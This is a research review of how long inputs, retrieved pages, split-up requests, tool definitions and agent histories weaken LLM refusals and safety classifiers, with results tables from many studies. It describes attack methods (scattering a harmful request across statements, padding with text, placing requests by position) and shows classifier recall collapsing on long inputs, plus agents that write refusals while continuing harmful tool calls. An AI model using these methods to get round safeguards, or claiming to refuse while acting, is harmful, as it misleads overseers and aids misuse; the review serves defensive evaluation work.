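In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave eight open models harmful requests along with a web page to fetch, and scored each answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score was 1.80 without a page, 2.66 with a relevant page and 1.72 with an irrelevant one. Even relevant pages that opposed the harmful act raised the average to 2.25. The harmful details were often absent from those pages, and hiding the words specific to the subject restored refusals.

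The opposing pages raised the score by 0.45 points. Nawal and colleagues report this as a 25% increase, but percentages mean little on a scale that starts at 1. The increase was less than 0.1 points for each of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but reached 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A document that contains the answer to a harmful question is a bigger problem. For *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) wrote 346 harmful questions from Wikipedia articles and controlled which documents each model received. The table shows how often the models answered correctly, in percent.

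| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same subject, no answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Wikipedia is a respectable source, so vetting sources would not have prevented this. The researchers also had three classifiers judge whether the answers were harmful. Documents on the same subject that lacked the answer clearly increased harmful answers only for Qwen2.5-7B. Random documents produced the fewest harmful answers, which is further evidence that length alone does not weaken refusals. But many of the refusals with random documents were only statements that the information was missing, which are weak evidence of safety.

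These results seem to conflict with the finding by An and colleagues that safe documents make most models less safe. The questions may explain part of the difference. Some questions in *RAG-Safety-Bench* depend on a detail from one article, which a model may be unable to supply without that article. More general harmful questions leave a model more room to add its own knowledge. The paragraphs that An and colleagues counted as safe may also have contained parts of an answer.

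### How many documents it takes

An and colleagues found that a single paragraph could noticeably change a model's behaviour and that more paragraphs tended to make it less safe. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, however, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that documents after the first had little further effect. Their Llama-3.2-3B agent became much less likely to refuse after retrieving one document. Running four searches that each retrieved ten documents lowered its refusal rate only slightly further.

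Yu and colleagues changed the number of searches along with the number of documents, so their test does not isolate document count. The agent with more documents was also worse at finding the right ones in a separate test, which could have hidden some of the effect of adding documents. But when the researchers improved its searches, safety did not get worse and was often slightly better. Both studies suggest that retrieving fewer documents would not fully restore refusals, because the first document already causes much of the drop.

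### Summarising and translating harmful text

A model can also produce harmful text without answering a harmful question. Fu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*, used automated attacks to make two models write harmful documents, then asked models to process them. Llama-2-7B agreed to summarise 31.6% of 1,000 documents chosen for variety, but to translate only 10.1%. Gemini Pro summarised 28 of 100 documents and translated 4.

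In most tasks, the models processed the longest documents more often than the shortest. Fu and colleagues suggest that developers trained models to be useful at many text-processing tasks but concentrated safety training on short questions.

By 2026, translation was a weaker point than summarization. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on nine routine tasks, each applied to 1,357 harmful texts. On average, 51.2% of translations and 40.0% of summaries contained harmful content, compared with 7.1% of responses when the model only had to write something new on the same topic.

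The reversal may be partly due to scoring. Fu and colleagues counted how often a model went ahead with the task, while Chu and colleagues had a classifier check the output for harmful content. A summary can leave out harmful details that a translation would keep, so translation could score worse even if models refused both tasks equally often.

Some newer models produced harmful output more often than older ones. Across all nine tasks, GPT-5.2 did so 35.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for GPT-4 Turbo. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 38.9%, while the much older Llama-3-8B's was 4.3%.

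Chu and colleagues also tested dilution, in which harmful text makes up a smaller share of the input. They built texts of about 1,000 tokens from ten passages and asked for translations. GPT-4 Turbo's rate of harmful output was 32 percentage points higher when one passage was harmful than when all ten were, and Llama-3-8B's was 29 points higher. The total length stayed the same, so the difference came from the mix of content. But a translation counted as harmful whether it contained one harmful passage or ten, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean more harmful text.

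In another test, the researchers told the models to check the text for safety before translating it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful output fell from 100% to 27.7%, and the other five models' rates fell below 5%. These models could evidently recognise the harmful text when told to look for it. But the test included no users with a good reason to want the translation, so the instruction might also block a lot of legitimate work.

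### When refusing is the mistake

Chu and colleagues count an accurate translation of harmful text as a failure. They compare models to professional translators, whose code of ethics requires them to turn down material that could harm the public. By contrast, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) classes a refusal to translate a harmful sentence as over-refusal, or declining a legitimate request. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) studies rewriting hate speech to remove the abuse, a task where toxic input is expected and cannot by itself justify a refusal.

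A model that translated everything would get the worst possible score under one rule and a perfect score under the other. GPT-5.2's higher rate could therefore reflect weaker safety, fewer needless refusals, or both.

The same ambiguity affects safety classifiers. When Nawal and colleagues showed Llama Guard 3 harmful requests with their web pages, it flagged 86.1% of the pairs, compared with 35.0% when they replaced the requests with a neutral instruction to summarise the same pages. Some of that drop may be missed danger, but some is probably correct, since summarising a web page is often harmless.

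Models can also fail at legitimate work without refusing. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) separates refusals from unrequested warnings, moral commentary and softened content. Softening may be the most serious of these in court, because a judge reading a toned-down translation of a threat may not know that anything is missing.

Suppose an extremist pamphlet contains ten pages of propaganda and one page of instructions for an attack. A user who claims to be a forum moderator uploads it with one of three instructions:

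- summarise the pamphlet and list the forum rules it breaks
- translate the pamphlet into French
- rewrite the pamphlet to attract more recruits

The model should write the summary. It should mention that the pamphlet includes attack instructions but leave out the steps, which a moderator doesn't need in order to remove the post. This is reasonable even if the user is lying, because the summary contains less dangerous information than the document they already have.

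The translation is the hard case because a moderator may need the exact wording of the propaganda, but a full translation would also give the attack instructions to people who could not read the original. A general-purpose chatbot should translate the propaganda, omit the attack steps and say clearly where it has done so. A court's own system, with verified users and controlled access, could reasonably provide the full translation.

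The model should refuse the rewrite, even for a genuine moderator. More effective propaganda has no use in moderation, and the result would be more dangerous than the original. The model could offer to explain the pamphlet's persuasion techniques instead.

A rule based only on the document would treat all three requests alike, so it would either block the summary or allow the rewrite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes sample instructions that take a similar approach. They tell the model to carry out the user's task, ignore any commands inside the document, and stay general or decline where the output would add harmful detail. A fair test of such a policy would pair each document with both legitimate and harmful instructions, and count both refused summaries and completed rewrites as failures.

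## Requests stated outright and requests the model must piece together

In most of the experiments so far, the harmful request appears in the input as a complete sentence. A long document can also contain the parts of a harmful plan without stating the plan, so the model discovers it only by putting the parts together. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, first released in February 2026 and later revised, compared the two cases on 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

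The researchers took 100 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions, and prepared each in four ways. The control input contains the request word for word. The other three versions use two, three or four short statements, none of which gives the whole request. With two statements, the model only has to read them together. With three, the statements form a chain in which each depends on the one before. With four, the model must supply a connecting idea that the statements leave out.

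Each version appeared either alone or scattered through old books in an input of 16,000 or 64,000 tokens. Every input ended with the same neutral question, which did not mention the harmful aim.

Another model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the safety rate is the share of answers that scored below 5. This rule is generous, because an answer that contains prohibited material but does not directly fulfil the request scores 4 and counts as safe. In one published example, GPT-OSS-20B walked through a software attack, added a reminder to use the knowledge responsibly, and received a 4. When the researchers compared three judge models, any two gave the same score at least 96% of the time.

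### Requests stated word for word

In the control, which places a plainly harmful request inside a long text, recent models mostly no longer fail. The average safety rate was 99.9% with no added text, 95.9% at 16,000 tokens and 94.5% at 64,000. Gemini 3 Flash was the clear exception. Its safety rate at 64,000 tokens was 55%, and it gave 45 of the roughly 83 fully harmful answers at that length. The other 14 models averaged about 97%.

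The researchers also ran three open models on all 520 AdvBench requests, which makes small differences easier to see. The table shows safety rates in percent for requests stated word for word.

| Model | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 99.2 | 96.7 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 100 | 95.2 | 96.3 |

GPT-OSS-120B went from no fully harmful answers to about 17, too large an increase to be chance. So these models do have a gap between short and long inputs, but it is only a few points. Llama-3.1-8B fell by about 60 points on the benchmark by Lu and colleagues, but there the user made the harmful request directly and the scoring was stricter.

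A model also counts as safe if it never finds the request, and GPT-OSS-20B retrieved harmless counterparts only 75% of the time at 64,000 tokens. But this weakness is too small to explain its safety score. It gave one fully harmful answer to the 100 harmful requests in the main test. If it also missed 25 of those requests, it still responded safely to 74 of the 75 it found, or nearly 99%.

Models may have ignored the requests because they took them for part of the book, and this is harder to rule out. Developers train models not to obey instructions in documents, as a defence against prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, reports a 99.79% success rate in resisting injected instructions in an internal test. Such training could produce a high score in the control even if the model would comply when a user typed the same request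 above the book.

Gemini 3 Flash's low score is ambiguous for the same reason. The model may be bad at recognising harm in a long text, or it may be unusually likely to act on whatever the text contains. Counting explicit refusals separately from answers that don't address the request would help distinguish the two.

### Requests in pieces

Safety was much lower when the models had to piece the request together. The table shows average safety rates in percent for all 15 models. The middle column combines the conditions with two, three and four statements, and the last two columns give the gap in percentage points.

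| Input length | Stated outright | Pieced together | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 99.9 | 55.6 | 44.4 | 40.4 to 48.4 |
| 16,000 tokens | 95.9 | 43.2 | 52.6 | 49.2 to 56.0 |
| 64,000 tokens | 94.5 | 41.9 | 52.6 | 49.2 to 56.1 |

Breaking up the request lowers the score by about 44 points before any long text is added, and adding 64,000 tokens of old books lowers it by another 14. Nearly all of the second drop occurs by 16,000 tokens, so lengthening the input from there to 64,000 has little further effect on average.

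The average hides large differences between models. These are the safety rates, in percent, for requests split into four statements.

| Model | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92 | 67 | 78 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93 | 48 | 37 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86 | 59 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 54 | 42 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B (Thinking) | 29 | 61 | 64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 11 | 14 |

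Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the GPT-OSS models were fairly safe on short inputs but became less safe as the text grew. Gemini 3 Flash was already unsafe on short inputs, so its safety had little room to fall. Qwen3-Next-80B became much safer on long inputs, or perhaps it lost track of the statements, since the scoring cannot distinguish the two.

General ability did not predict these results. Gemini 3 Flash ranks above GPT-5.2 for mathematics on LMArena, a public leaderboard, but was far less safe here. The problem also affects models that do not reason before they answer. GPT-4.1, one such model, averaged 24% over the three split conditions with no added text and 16% at 64,000 tokens, compared with 100% and 91% when the request was explicit.

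Safety scores also depend on which requests a researcher picks. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 40% on the split AdvBench requests but 69% on 100 split requests from HarmBench. Having a different model write the statements mattered less, changing GPT-OSS-20B's scores by an average of 3.4 points.

### What the gap measures

The researchers argue that models work out the harmful aim but then fail to apply their safety training to it. To check that the models could piece together a request, they built harmless tasks with the same structure. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3 Flash pieced these together correctly 95% to 100% of the time in every condition, including at 64,000 tokens. These scores are all multiples of five, which suggests that the test had few tasks, perhaps 20. Even so, Gemini 3 Flash clearly had little difficulty combining the statements, and its safety rate on the harmful versions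 at 64,000 tokens was between 2% and 14%.

This makes poor reading an unlikely cause. Poor reading would in any case have raised the safety rates, because a model cannot fulfil a request it cannot piece together.

However, the split conditions differ from the control in more than the need for inference. In the published examples, the statements are pieces of the answer, not of the request. The control therefore contains only a request, whereas the split conditions include much of the information needed to fulfil it but no sign that anyone wants to use it. A model can respond by putting the supplied facts in order, which is close to summarising a harmful document. Chu and colleagues found harmful content in 40% of the summaries that models wrote of such texts.

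The scores fit this reading at least as well as the researchers' own. With no added text, average safety was 60% for two statements, 54% for three and 52% for four. Two adjacent statements require hardly any inference, yet they account for 40 points of the loss. The conditions that demand deduction add only 6 to 8 more. If models failed because the harm was hard to infer, the harder conditions should account for more of the loss. The researchers caution that the three conditions differ in several ways, including the number of statements, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reasoning depth.

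A useful control would present the same information in a single passage, with nothing to infer, followed by the same neutral question. A low safety rate would show that the missing request matters more than the missing connections. A complementary test would keep the statements split but add the explicit request.

A full answer in the split conditions may not always be a failure. A security analyst might paste in scattered notes about an attack and ask how they fit together, and the neutral question does not distinguish that analyst from an attacker. Safety rates were lowest for the 28 requests about cybercrime, an area where legitimate professionals handle this kind of material every day. They averaged 33% over the split conditions and all lengths, compared with 62% for the 11 requests about harassment and bullying.

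Some of the answers go well beyond reorganizing the statements, though. In one published example, the model added practical steps that the statements did not contain. In 161 of the 300 sets, a separate model flagged at least one statement as hinting at harm on its own, so the models often had a reason to be careful before combining the statements.

### Length, spacing and the surrounding subject

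Adding old books to an input makes it longer and also moves the statements apart. The researchers' spacing test gives a separate estimate of each effect for GPT-OSS-120B. With no added text, the model's average safety rate on split requests was 91%. In 1,000 tokens of text, it was 92% when the statements stayed side by side and 77% when they were scattered. At 16,000 tokens, the rates were 79% and 58%. Of the 33 points the model lost with scattered statements at 16,000 tokens, about 12 came from the extra text and 21 from the spacing.

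The original version of the study also replaced the old books with educational prose on the subject of the request. This comes close to separating the effect of length from the effect of subject. The table gives GPT-OSS-120B's safety rates in percent.

| Input length | Pieced together, old books | Pieced together, related prose | Stated outright, old books | Stated outright, related prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
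| No added text | 91 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| 4,000 tokens | 69 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 16,000 tokens | 58 | 78 | 99 | 100 |
| 64,000 tokens | 40 | 72 | 98 | 98 |

The two versions are the same test when no text is added, so the three-point difference in the first row is noise. The 32-point difference at 64,000 tokens is not noise, and related prose made the model safer, which is the opposite of what Lu and colleagues and Shah and colleagues found.

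The researchers suggest that prose on the same subject makes the harmful aim clearer, while an unrelated book hides it. The related prose may also have reminded the model that the activity was a crime, because the researchers asked for it to include legal and regulatory information. The statements would also be harder to pick out from text on the same subject, and a model that overlooked one would probably count as safe. The researchers could test this by repeating their check with harmless tasks, with related prose around the statements.

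A difference in what the user asks may explain the conflict with the earlier work. When a user attaches a respectable document to a harmful request, the document can make the request look legitimate. Here the user asks a neutral question, so there is no suspicious request for the document to legitimize. This may also be why related prose did not weaken GPT-OSS-120B's safety when the request was explicit. That result is for one model and does not show that related text is generally protective.

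### Reasoning effort

GPT-OSS-120B has a setting for how much it reasons before answering, and changing that setting had a larger effect than most changes to the input. The table shows the model's results on split requests.

| Measure | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rate with no added text, % | 72 | 91 | 92 |
| Safety rate at 64,000 tokens, % | 12 | 40 | 63 |
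| Average safety rate over seven lengths, % | 27.0 | 64.6 | 80.4 |
| Average reasoning tokens | 50 | 220 | 599 |

Given the same text, the model was five times as likely to respond safely at high effort as at low effort. It still gave fully harmful answers to 37% of the requests at 64,000 tokens.

At low reasoning effort, the safety rate was 31% for two statements and 21% for four. At high effort, it was about 80% for both. The researchers suggest that a model with little room to reason uses it all to assemble the request, leaving none to judge it. The published reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B is consistent with that. At low effort, the model goes straight from finding the statements to planning the answer. At high effort, it drafts much of an answer, then checks whether its rules allow one and refuses.

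This seems to contradict *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, in which long reasoning weakened refusals. The results probably differ because the model in that paper reasoned for thousands of tokens about a harmless problem, while here it reasons for a few hundred about the material it has to judge. There is therefore a good chance that the harm will come up. More reasoning may help only when it gives the model a chance to consider whether it should answer.

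High effort adds little to the cost of processing a long document, although the researchers describe the extra reasoning as costly. It uses 12 times as much reasoning as low effort, but 599 tokens is less than 1% of a 64,000-token input. Even if a reasoning token costs five times as much as an input token, the reasoning would add less than 5% to the cost of reading the document. Cost is a better argument against high effort on short inputs, where the model was already about as safe at medium effort.

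A reminder can have some of the same effect. The researchers added a system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer) telling the model to consider the possible harm of the combined information. They then measured over-refusal on 100 harmless but sensitive questions at three lengths.

| Model | Safety, no reminder | Safety, reminder | Over-refusal, no reminder | Over-refusal, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
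| GPT-OSS-20B | 68 | 97 | 4.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 76 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 99 | 2.3 | 13.3 |

GPT-4.1's improvement is the most informative because this model does not reason before answering. It could already recognise most of the harmful aims but did not check for them. GPT-5.2 became almost perfectly safe on this test, but its refusals of harmless questions rose from about 7 in 300 to 40 in 300. The loss of helpfulness could be greater, since the study counted only complete refusals and not answers that left out something useful.

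Anthropic similarly reports that safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved how Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests, both in single messages and in longer conversations. Those instructions cover harmful requests in general, so the result does not show how well they work on a request scattered through a document.

### What developers test

OpenAI's safety documents for models released since the study describe a related test. Some of the conversations used to evaluate GPT-6 Astra concern self-harm or violence, and the user's intent typically becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole. OpenAI reports significant gains on all of these sets of conversations. This is the closest thing to a developer's own test of inferred requests. However, it requires the model to detect that a person may be in danger or dangerous and try to calm the situation, whereas the study required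 models to infer a request from a set of facts.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra also says that the model resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories", meaning longer sequences of messages or actions. The system card's jailbreak tests include attackers that adapt over several turns, and the card reports how often the model resists as the number of attempts grows. These results show that GPT-6 Astra withstands repeated attacks better than earlier models. However, the card's sections on harmful requests and jailbreaks do not break the results down by input length, so they do not show whether the model is as safe with a 64,000-token document as with a single sentence.

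Anthropic organises its testing along similar lines. A system card from February 2026 lists its evaluations of single requests, harder single requests, ambiguous contexts and multi-turn conversations. Anthropic found that in multi-turn conversations, Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5, and Opus 5 was about as safe as Opus 4.8, although Opus 5's replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than is desirable for reducing harm.

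Results from conversations are a poor substitute for results at a fixed input length. Ten short exchanges may total only a few thousand tokens, and each gives the model a new user message to judge. A long document arrives all at once and may contain no request. Developers could take the harmful requests they already use in single-message tests, place them in inputs of 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, and publish the refusal rates side by side. They would need to present some of these requests as the user's own instructions, because a model that ignores a sentence in an old book might still comply when the user asks.

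## Long inputs to agents that use tools

A one-sentence request to an agent can turn into a long input without anyone pasting in a document. An agent calls tools, which are functions such as a web search or a command that sends an email. The software adds each result to the context window, and the model reads all the accumulated text before it chooses the next step. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose input contained, in this order, the system instructions, the user's goal, the policies in force, the tool definitions, stored memories, the conversation so far and the latest result.

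This text builds up quickly. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found an average of more than nine requests per session and about 11 tool calls per request, or roughly 100 calls per session. The robot controller in *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) can take hundreds of steps in one episode. By the time the arm nears an obstacle, the instruction to avoid it is tens of thousands of tokens back. Agents sometimes lose track of such instructions. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 broke a safety rule from many turns earlier at a rate of 11.5%, with no harmful request involved.

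A harmful request can come at the start of an agent's session, before tool results accumulate, or at the end, after hours of ordinary work.

### From chatbot to browser agent

*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on 100 harmful tasks, first as chatbots and then as agents controlling a web browser. GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks as a chatbot and 74% as an agent. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted the fewest as agents, at 11% and 10%.

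An agent has a longer input than a chatbot and a different role, so either could explain the gap. To test the effect of length, the researchers put the 24,927-token HTML of a Wikipedia page in front of each chat request. Harmful answers increased only for Gemini 1.5 Pro, by three requests in 100, while GPT-4o gave slightly fewer.

The researchers' conclusion that a long context alone does not jailbreak a model is too broad. Their control combined unrelated HTML with a request at the very end, and Shah and colleagues later found that each of these choices weakens refusals less than the alternatives do. The control does show that not every 25,000-token text raises the rate from 12% to 74%.

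### How AgentHarm works

Most later work uses *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), a set of 110 basic harmful agent tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime. Each task comes in four versions, with detailed or open-ended instructions and with or without a hint about which tool to call first. Each also has a harmless counterpart. For example, the counterpart to ordering a forged passport is reporting a lost passport to a consulate.

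The tools are simulated, so no email is sent. Each task has its own checklist, and an agent earns points for steps such as calling the right tools in the right order, so it can get a partial score for completing part of the task. A separate judge looks for refusals in all of the agent's messages, because some agents refuse only after several tool calls.

A full run of AgentHarm's public tasks used 0.5 to 1.5 million tokens, or a few thousand per task. An ordinary AgentHarm score therefore measures behavior on short inputs.

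### Adding up to 200,000 tokens

*When Refusals Fail*, which Hadeliya and colleagues released in December 2025, lengthened these tasks with 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of padding, placed before or after the task. The padding was one of four kinds:

- random tokens
- passages from fiction
- encyclopedia articles and textbook material related to the category of harm
- other AgentHarm tasks, which the model was told to ignore

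As inputs grew longer, refusal rates changed differently across the four models. GPT-4.1-nano's rate rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell, but the size of the fall is unclear. The abstract gives a final rate of about 10%, while the body of the paper describes the rate as halving, which would leave it near 40%. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate up to 150,000 tokens, the most it could handle in this setup. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 10% to 20% of the time in most categories, and its rate changed little until the input neared the model's limit.

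The padding also made the agents worse at their tasks. Models with context windows of one to two million tokens lost more than half their performance at 100,000 tokens, on both harmless and harmful tasks.

### Why refusal rates mislead here

Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell, but its success on harmless tasks also collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. An agent that agrees to commit fraud but cannot operate the tools does little damage. With invented values, an agent that refuses 80% of harmful requests and otherwise completes 90% of the work scores 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for expected harm. If its refusal rate and ability both drop to 10%, it scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, half as much. The danger is that a later model could refuse just as rarely but keep its 90% ability at 100,000 tokens, which would raise the score to 0.81.

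GPT-4.1-nano's rising refusal rate could likewise reflect either caution or confusion. Refusals in categories such as financial fraud jumped at around 50,000 tokens, while performance on harmless tasks stayed fairly stable until 100,000, which suggests that caution explains at least part of the rise. Even so, feeding an agent 200,000 tokens of noise is not a practical way to make it safer.

The study has other limits. The researchers used only the easiest version of AgentHarm, with detailed instructions and a hint, to keep planning failures out of the results. They tested four models, none of them Claude models. They accessed the models through outside providers, whose filters may have caused some of the refusals. They also used a different judge and a stricter definition of refusal for GPT-5, because it often offered a harmless alternative that the first judge missed.

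The padding is the largest limitation. The researchers acknowledge that random tokens and novels don't resemble the text that fills an agent's context window. Padding made of other tasks is more realistic, but some of those tasks are harmful themselves, so a model might refuse because of the padding.

### Refusals that come too late

An agent may run a search, open an account or send a message before it refuses a request, whereas a chatbot has usually done nothing before refusing. Hadeliya and colleagues separated immediate refusals from those that came after at least one tool call. They found that long padding raised the share of late refusals, especially for Grok 4 Fast, which also refused less often as inputs grew.

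How much a late refusal matters depends on what the agent did before it. An agent that searches for a forger and then declines to write to one does little harm, but an agent that posts a defamatory message and then declines to post a second has failed, even though both runs count as refusals. Some late refusals are reasonable, since an early step can be innocent and its result can reveal the task's purpose. A useful score would record the most serious action the agent took before it stopped.

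A refusal may not stop the agent either. Kumar and colleagues found runs in which an agent apologised, said it could not help, and then kept clicking. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that 33.6% of the harmful tool calls that went ahead came with a written refusal. Anyone who measures an agent's safety by reading only its messages will miss these cases.

### The effect of the tools themselves

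Two studies from 2026 separate the effect of the agent's role from that of input length much better than the Wikipedia page did. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) gave AgentHarm requests to eight open models and changed the setting one step at a time. The table shows refusal rates in percent for four of the models.

| Model | Chat | Agent wording, no tools | Tools visible | Told to call a tool |
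|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 79.4 |

Telling a model that it is an agent had almost no effect, but refusals fell in all eight models when they were shown the tools, even though the prompt in that condition asked for a reply in words. The size of the drop is less certain than its direction because the scoring method changes between the second and third columns. A judge model scored the chat replies, but in the tool conditions the researchers checked whether the model called one of the functions the task needs. A model that called a search function therefore counts as complying, even if it would have refused at the next step.

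In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how well the pattern of activity associated with refusal in three small models separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.927 in a chat and 0.740 with the full agent input. Lengthening the chat to match the agent input lowered the score only to 0.916. Most of the loss came from the tool definitions, and rewriting them as plain text instead of structured code raised the score to 0.885. They suggest that training has taught models to treat that code format as a cue to act.

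Together these results show that a few tool definitions are enough to produce much of the gap that Kumar and colleagues found, and that length contributes little. Both experiments measured the model's response at the start of a task, so they do not show what happens after 100 tool calls.

### Harmful requests in real histories

The closest test of that is *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026). Seven open models completed between 0 and 20 ordinary tasks with working simulated tools and then received one of 400 harmful requests. All seven were safer after completing ordinary tasks. The table shows the percentage of requests on which the agent took no harmful action and showed no intention of taking one.

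| Model | No earlier tasks | 1 task | 5 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7 | 38.8 | 55.1 | 57.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6 | 46.2 | 53.2 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1 | 60.2 | 62.8 | 67.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 82.9 | 87.7 | 90.0 | 91.8 |

The average gain on AgentHarm was 23 points. No model lost more than four points on either of two tests of harmless tool use, so the agents had not simply stopped working. The gain is therefore better evidence about safety than the rise in GPT-4.1-nano's refusals.

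Length alone does not explain the improvement. When the researchers replaced the earlier requests with random text and kept the agent's replies, Llama-3.3-70B gained 2 points instead of 38. Qwen3.5-9B, however, gained more from a wholly random history than from a real one. Sun and colleagues propose that ordinary tasks activate a more careful "agent persona", but this mostly describes the effect rather than explaining it.

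*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma et al., 2026) found the opposite with 11 models that read images. Each model got a harmful request about a picture, with or without tools to zoom in, read text or run code before answering. On average, the models failed to refuse 32.3% of the time without tools and 38.0% with them. Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 20.8% to 25.5%, and GPT-5.4's from 14.6% to 16.8%.

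Failures became more common as the number of tool calls grew, which the researchers attribute to models losing track of the request among the tool results. But each model controlled how many calls it made. A model that is going to refuse has no reason to zoom in on the image, so the decision to comply may lead to more calls. In a more convincing test, repeating the request and the image just before the final answer lowered the failure rate by 7.6%. If that is a relative change, it comes to about three percentage points, or half of the increase in failures caused by the tools. Because the repetition makes the input longer, the benefit must come from the repeated content or its position.

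The content of the tool results had little effect on the failure rate, which was 34.2% with a zoom tool that returned the original picture unchanged and 34.0% with a working one.

The position of the harmful request could explain why the two studies' results differ. Sun and colleagues always put it after the history, whereas Takehi and colleagues put it first, before the tool results. Shah and colleagues saw the same difference when they moved a browser agent's goal within a fixed prompt. If position is the reason, an agent is most vulnerable in the middle of a long harmful task it has already accepted, and a test that adds a harmful request to the end of a long history will miss this. The studies also differ in their models, tasks and scoring, so a direct test would have to run the same requests in both positions within the same history.

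Sun and colleagues recommend that developers have an agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before users interact with it. This takes little effort and would probably help with the models they tested. However, they did not test any closed models, and their advice does not address tool results that accumulate after the request.

It also assumes that the history is harmless. In tests by Asif and colleagues, a simulated user kept pressing for a prohibited action and changed tactics in response to the agent's replies. GPT-4o carried out unsafe actions in 5% of cases when the exchange stopped after one turn and 22% when it ran to full length. The rate was 11% when the user could not see the agent's replies, so adapting the persuasion to those replies accounted for much of the increase. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 0% after one turn to 2% at full length.

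## Safety classifiers that read long inputs

Developers can add a safety classifier, a separate model that labels text safe or unsafe, so that they don't have to rely on the main model to refuse. An input classifier reads the user's message before the main model answers, and the software blocks the message if the label is unsafe. An output classifier reads the reply before the user sees it. It usually reads the user's message too, since a reply can be hard to judge without the question. Many classifiers are small language models trained on labelled examples. Most of those examples are short, so long inputs could weaken classifiers as they weaken a chatbot's refusals.

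Some classifiers cannot read a long input in a single pass. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, which detects jailbreaks and prompt injection, has a context window of 512 tokens, or about 380 words. Meta recommends splitting longer prompts and scanning the pieces in parallel.

### Fifteen classifiers on inputs of up to 32,768 words

The broadest test of classifiers on long inputs is *LongGuard*, from August 2026. The researchers took harmful and harmless passages from 17 public safety benchmarks and surrounded each with text from English Wikipedia, producing inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. They first screened the Wikipedia text with several classifiers and discarded any stretch that any of them labelled unsafe. Of the 30,400 inputs, 17,600 contained a harmful passage.

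Unsafe recall is the share of harmful inputs that a classifier labels unsafe, and safe recall is the share of harmless inputs that it labels safe. The table shows both, in percent, for seven of the classifiers.

| Classifier | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 4,096 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Safe recall, 256 words | Safe recall, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.3 | 68.9 | 81.1 | 79.9 |
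| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 87.0 | 50.3 | 67.2 | 77.8 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 88.4 | 63.3 | 44.5 | 81.5 | 89.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1 | 25.9 | 14.5 | 92.1 | 98.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 92.6 | 98.6 |
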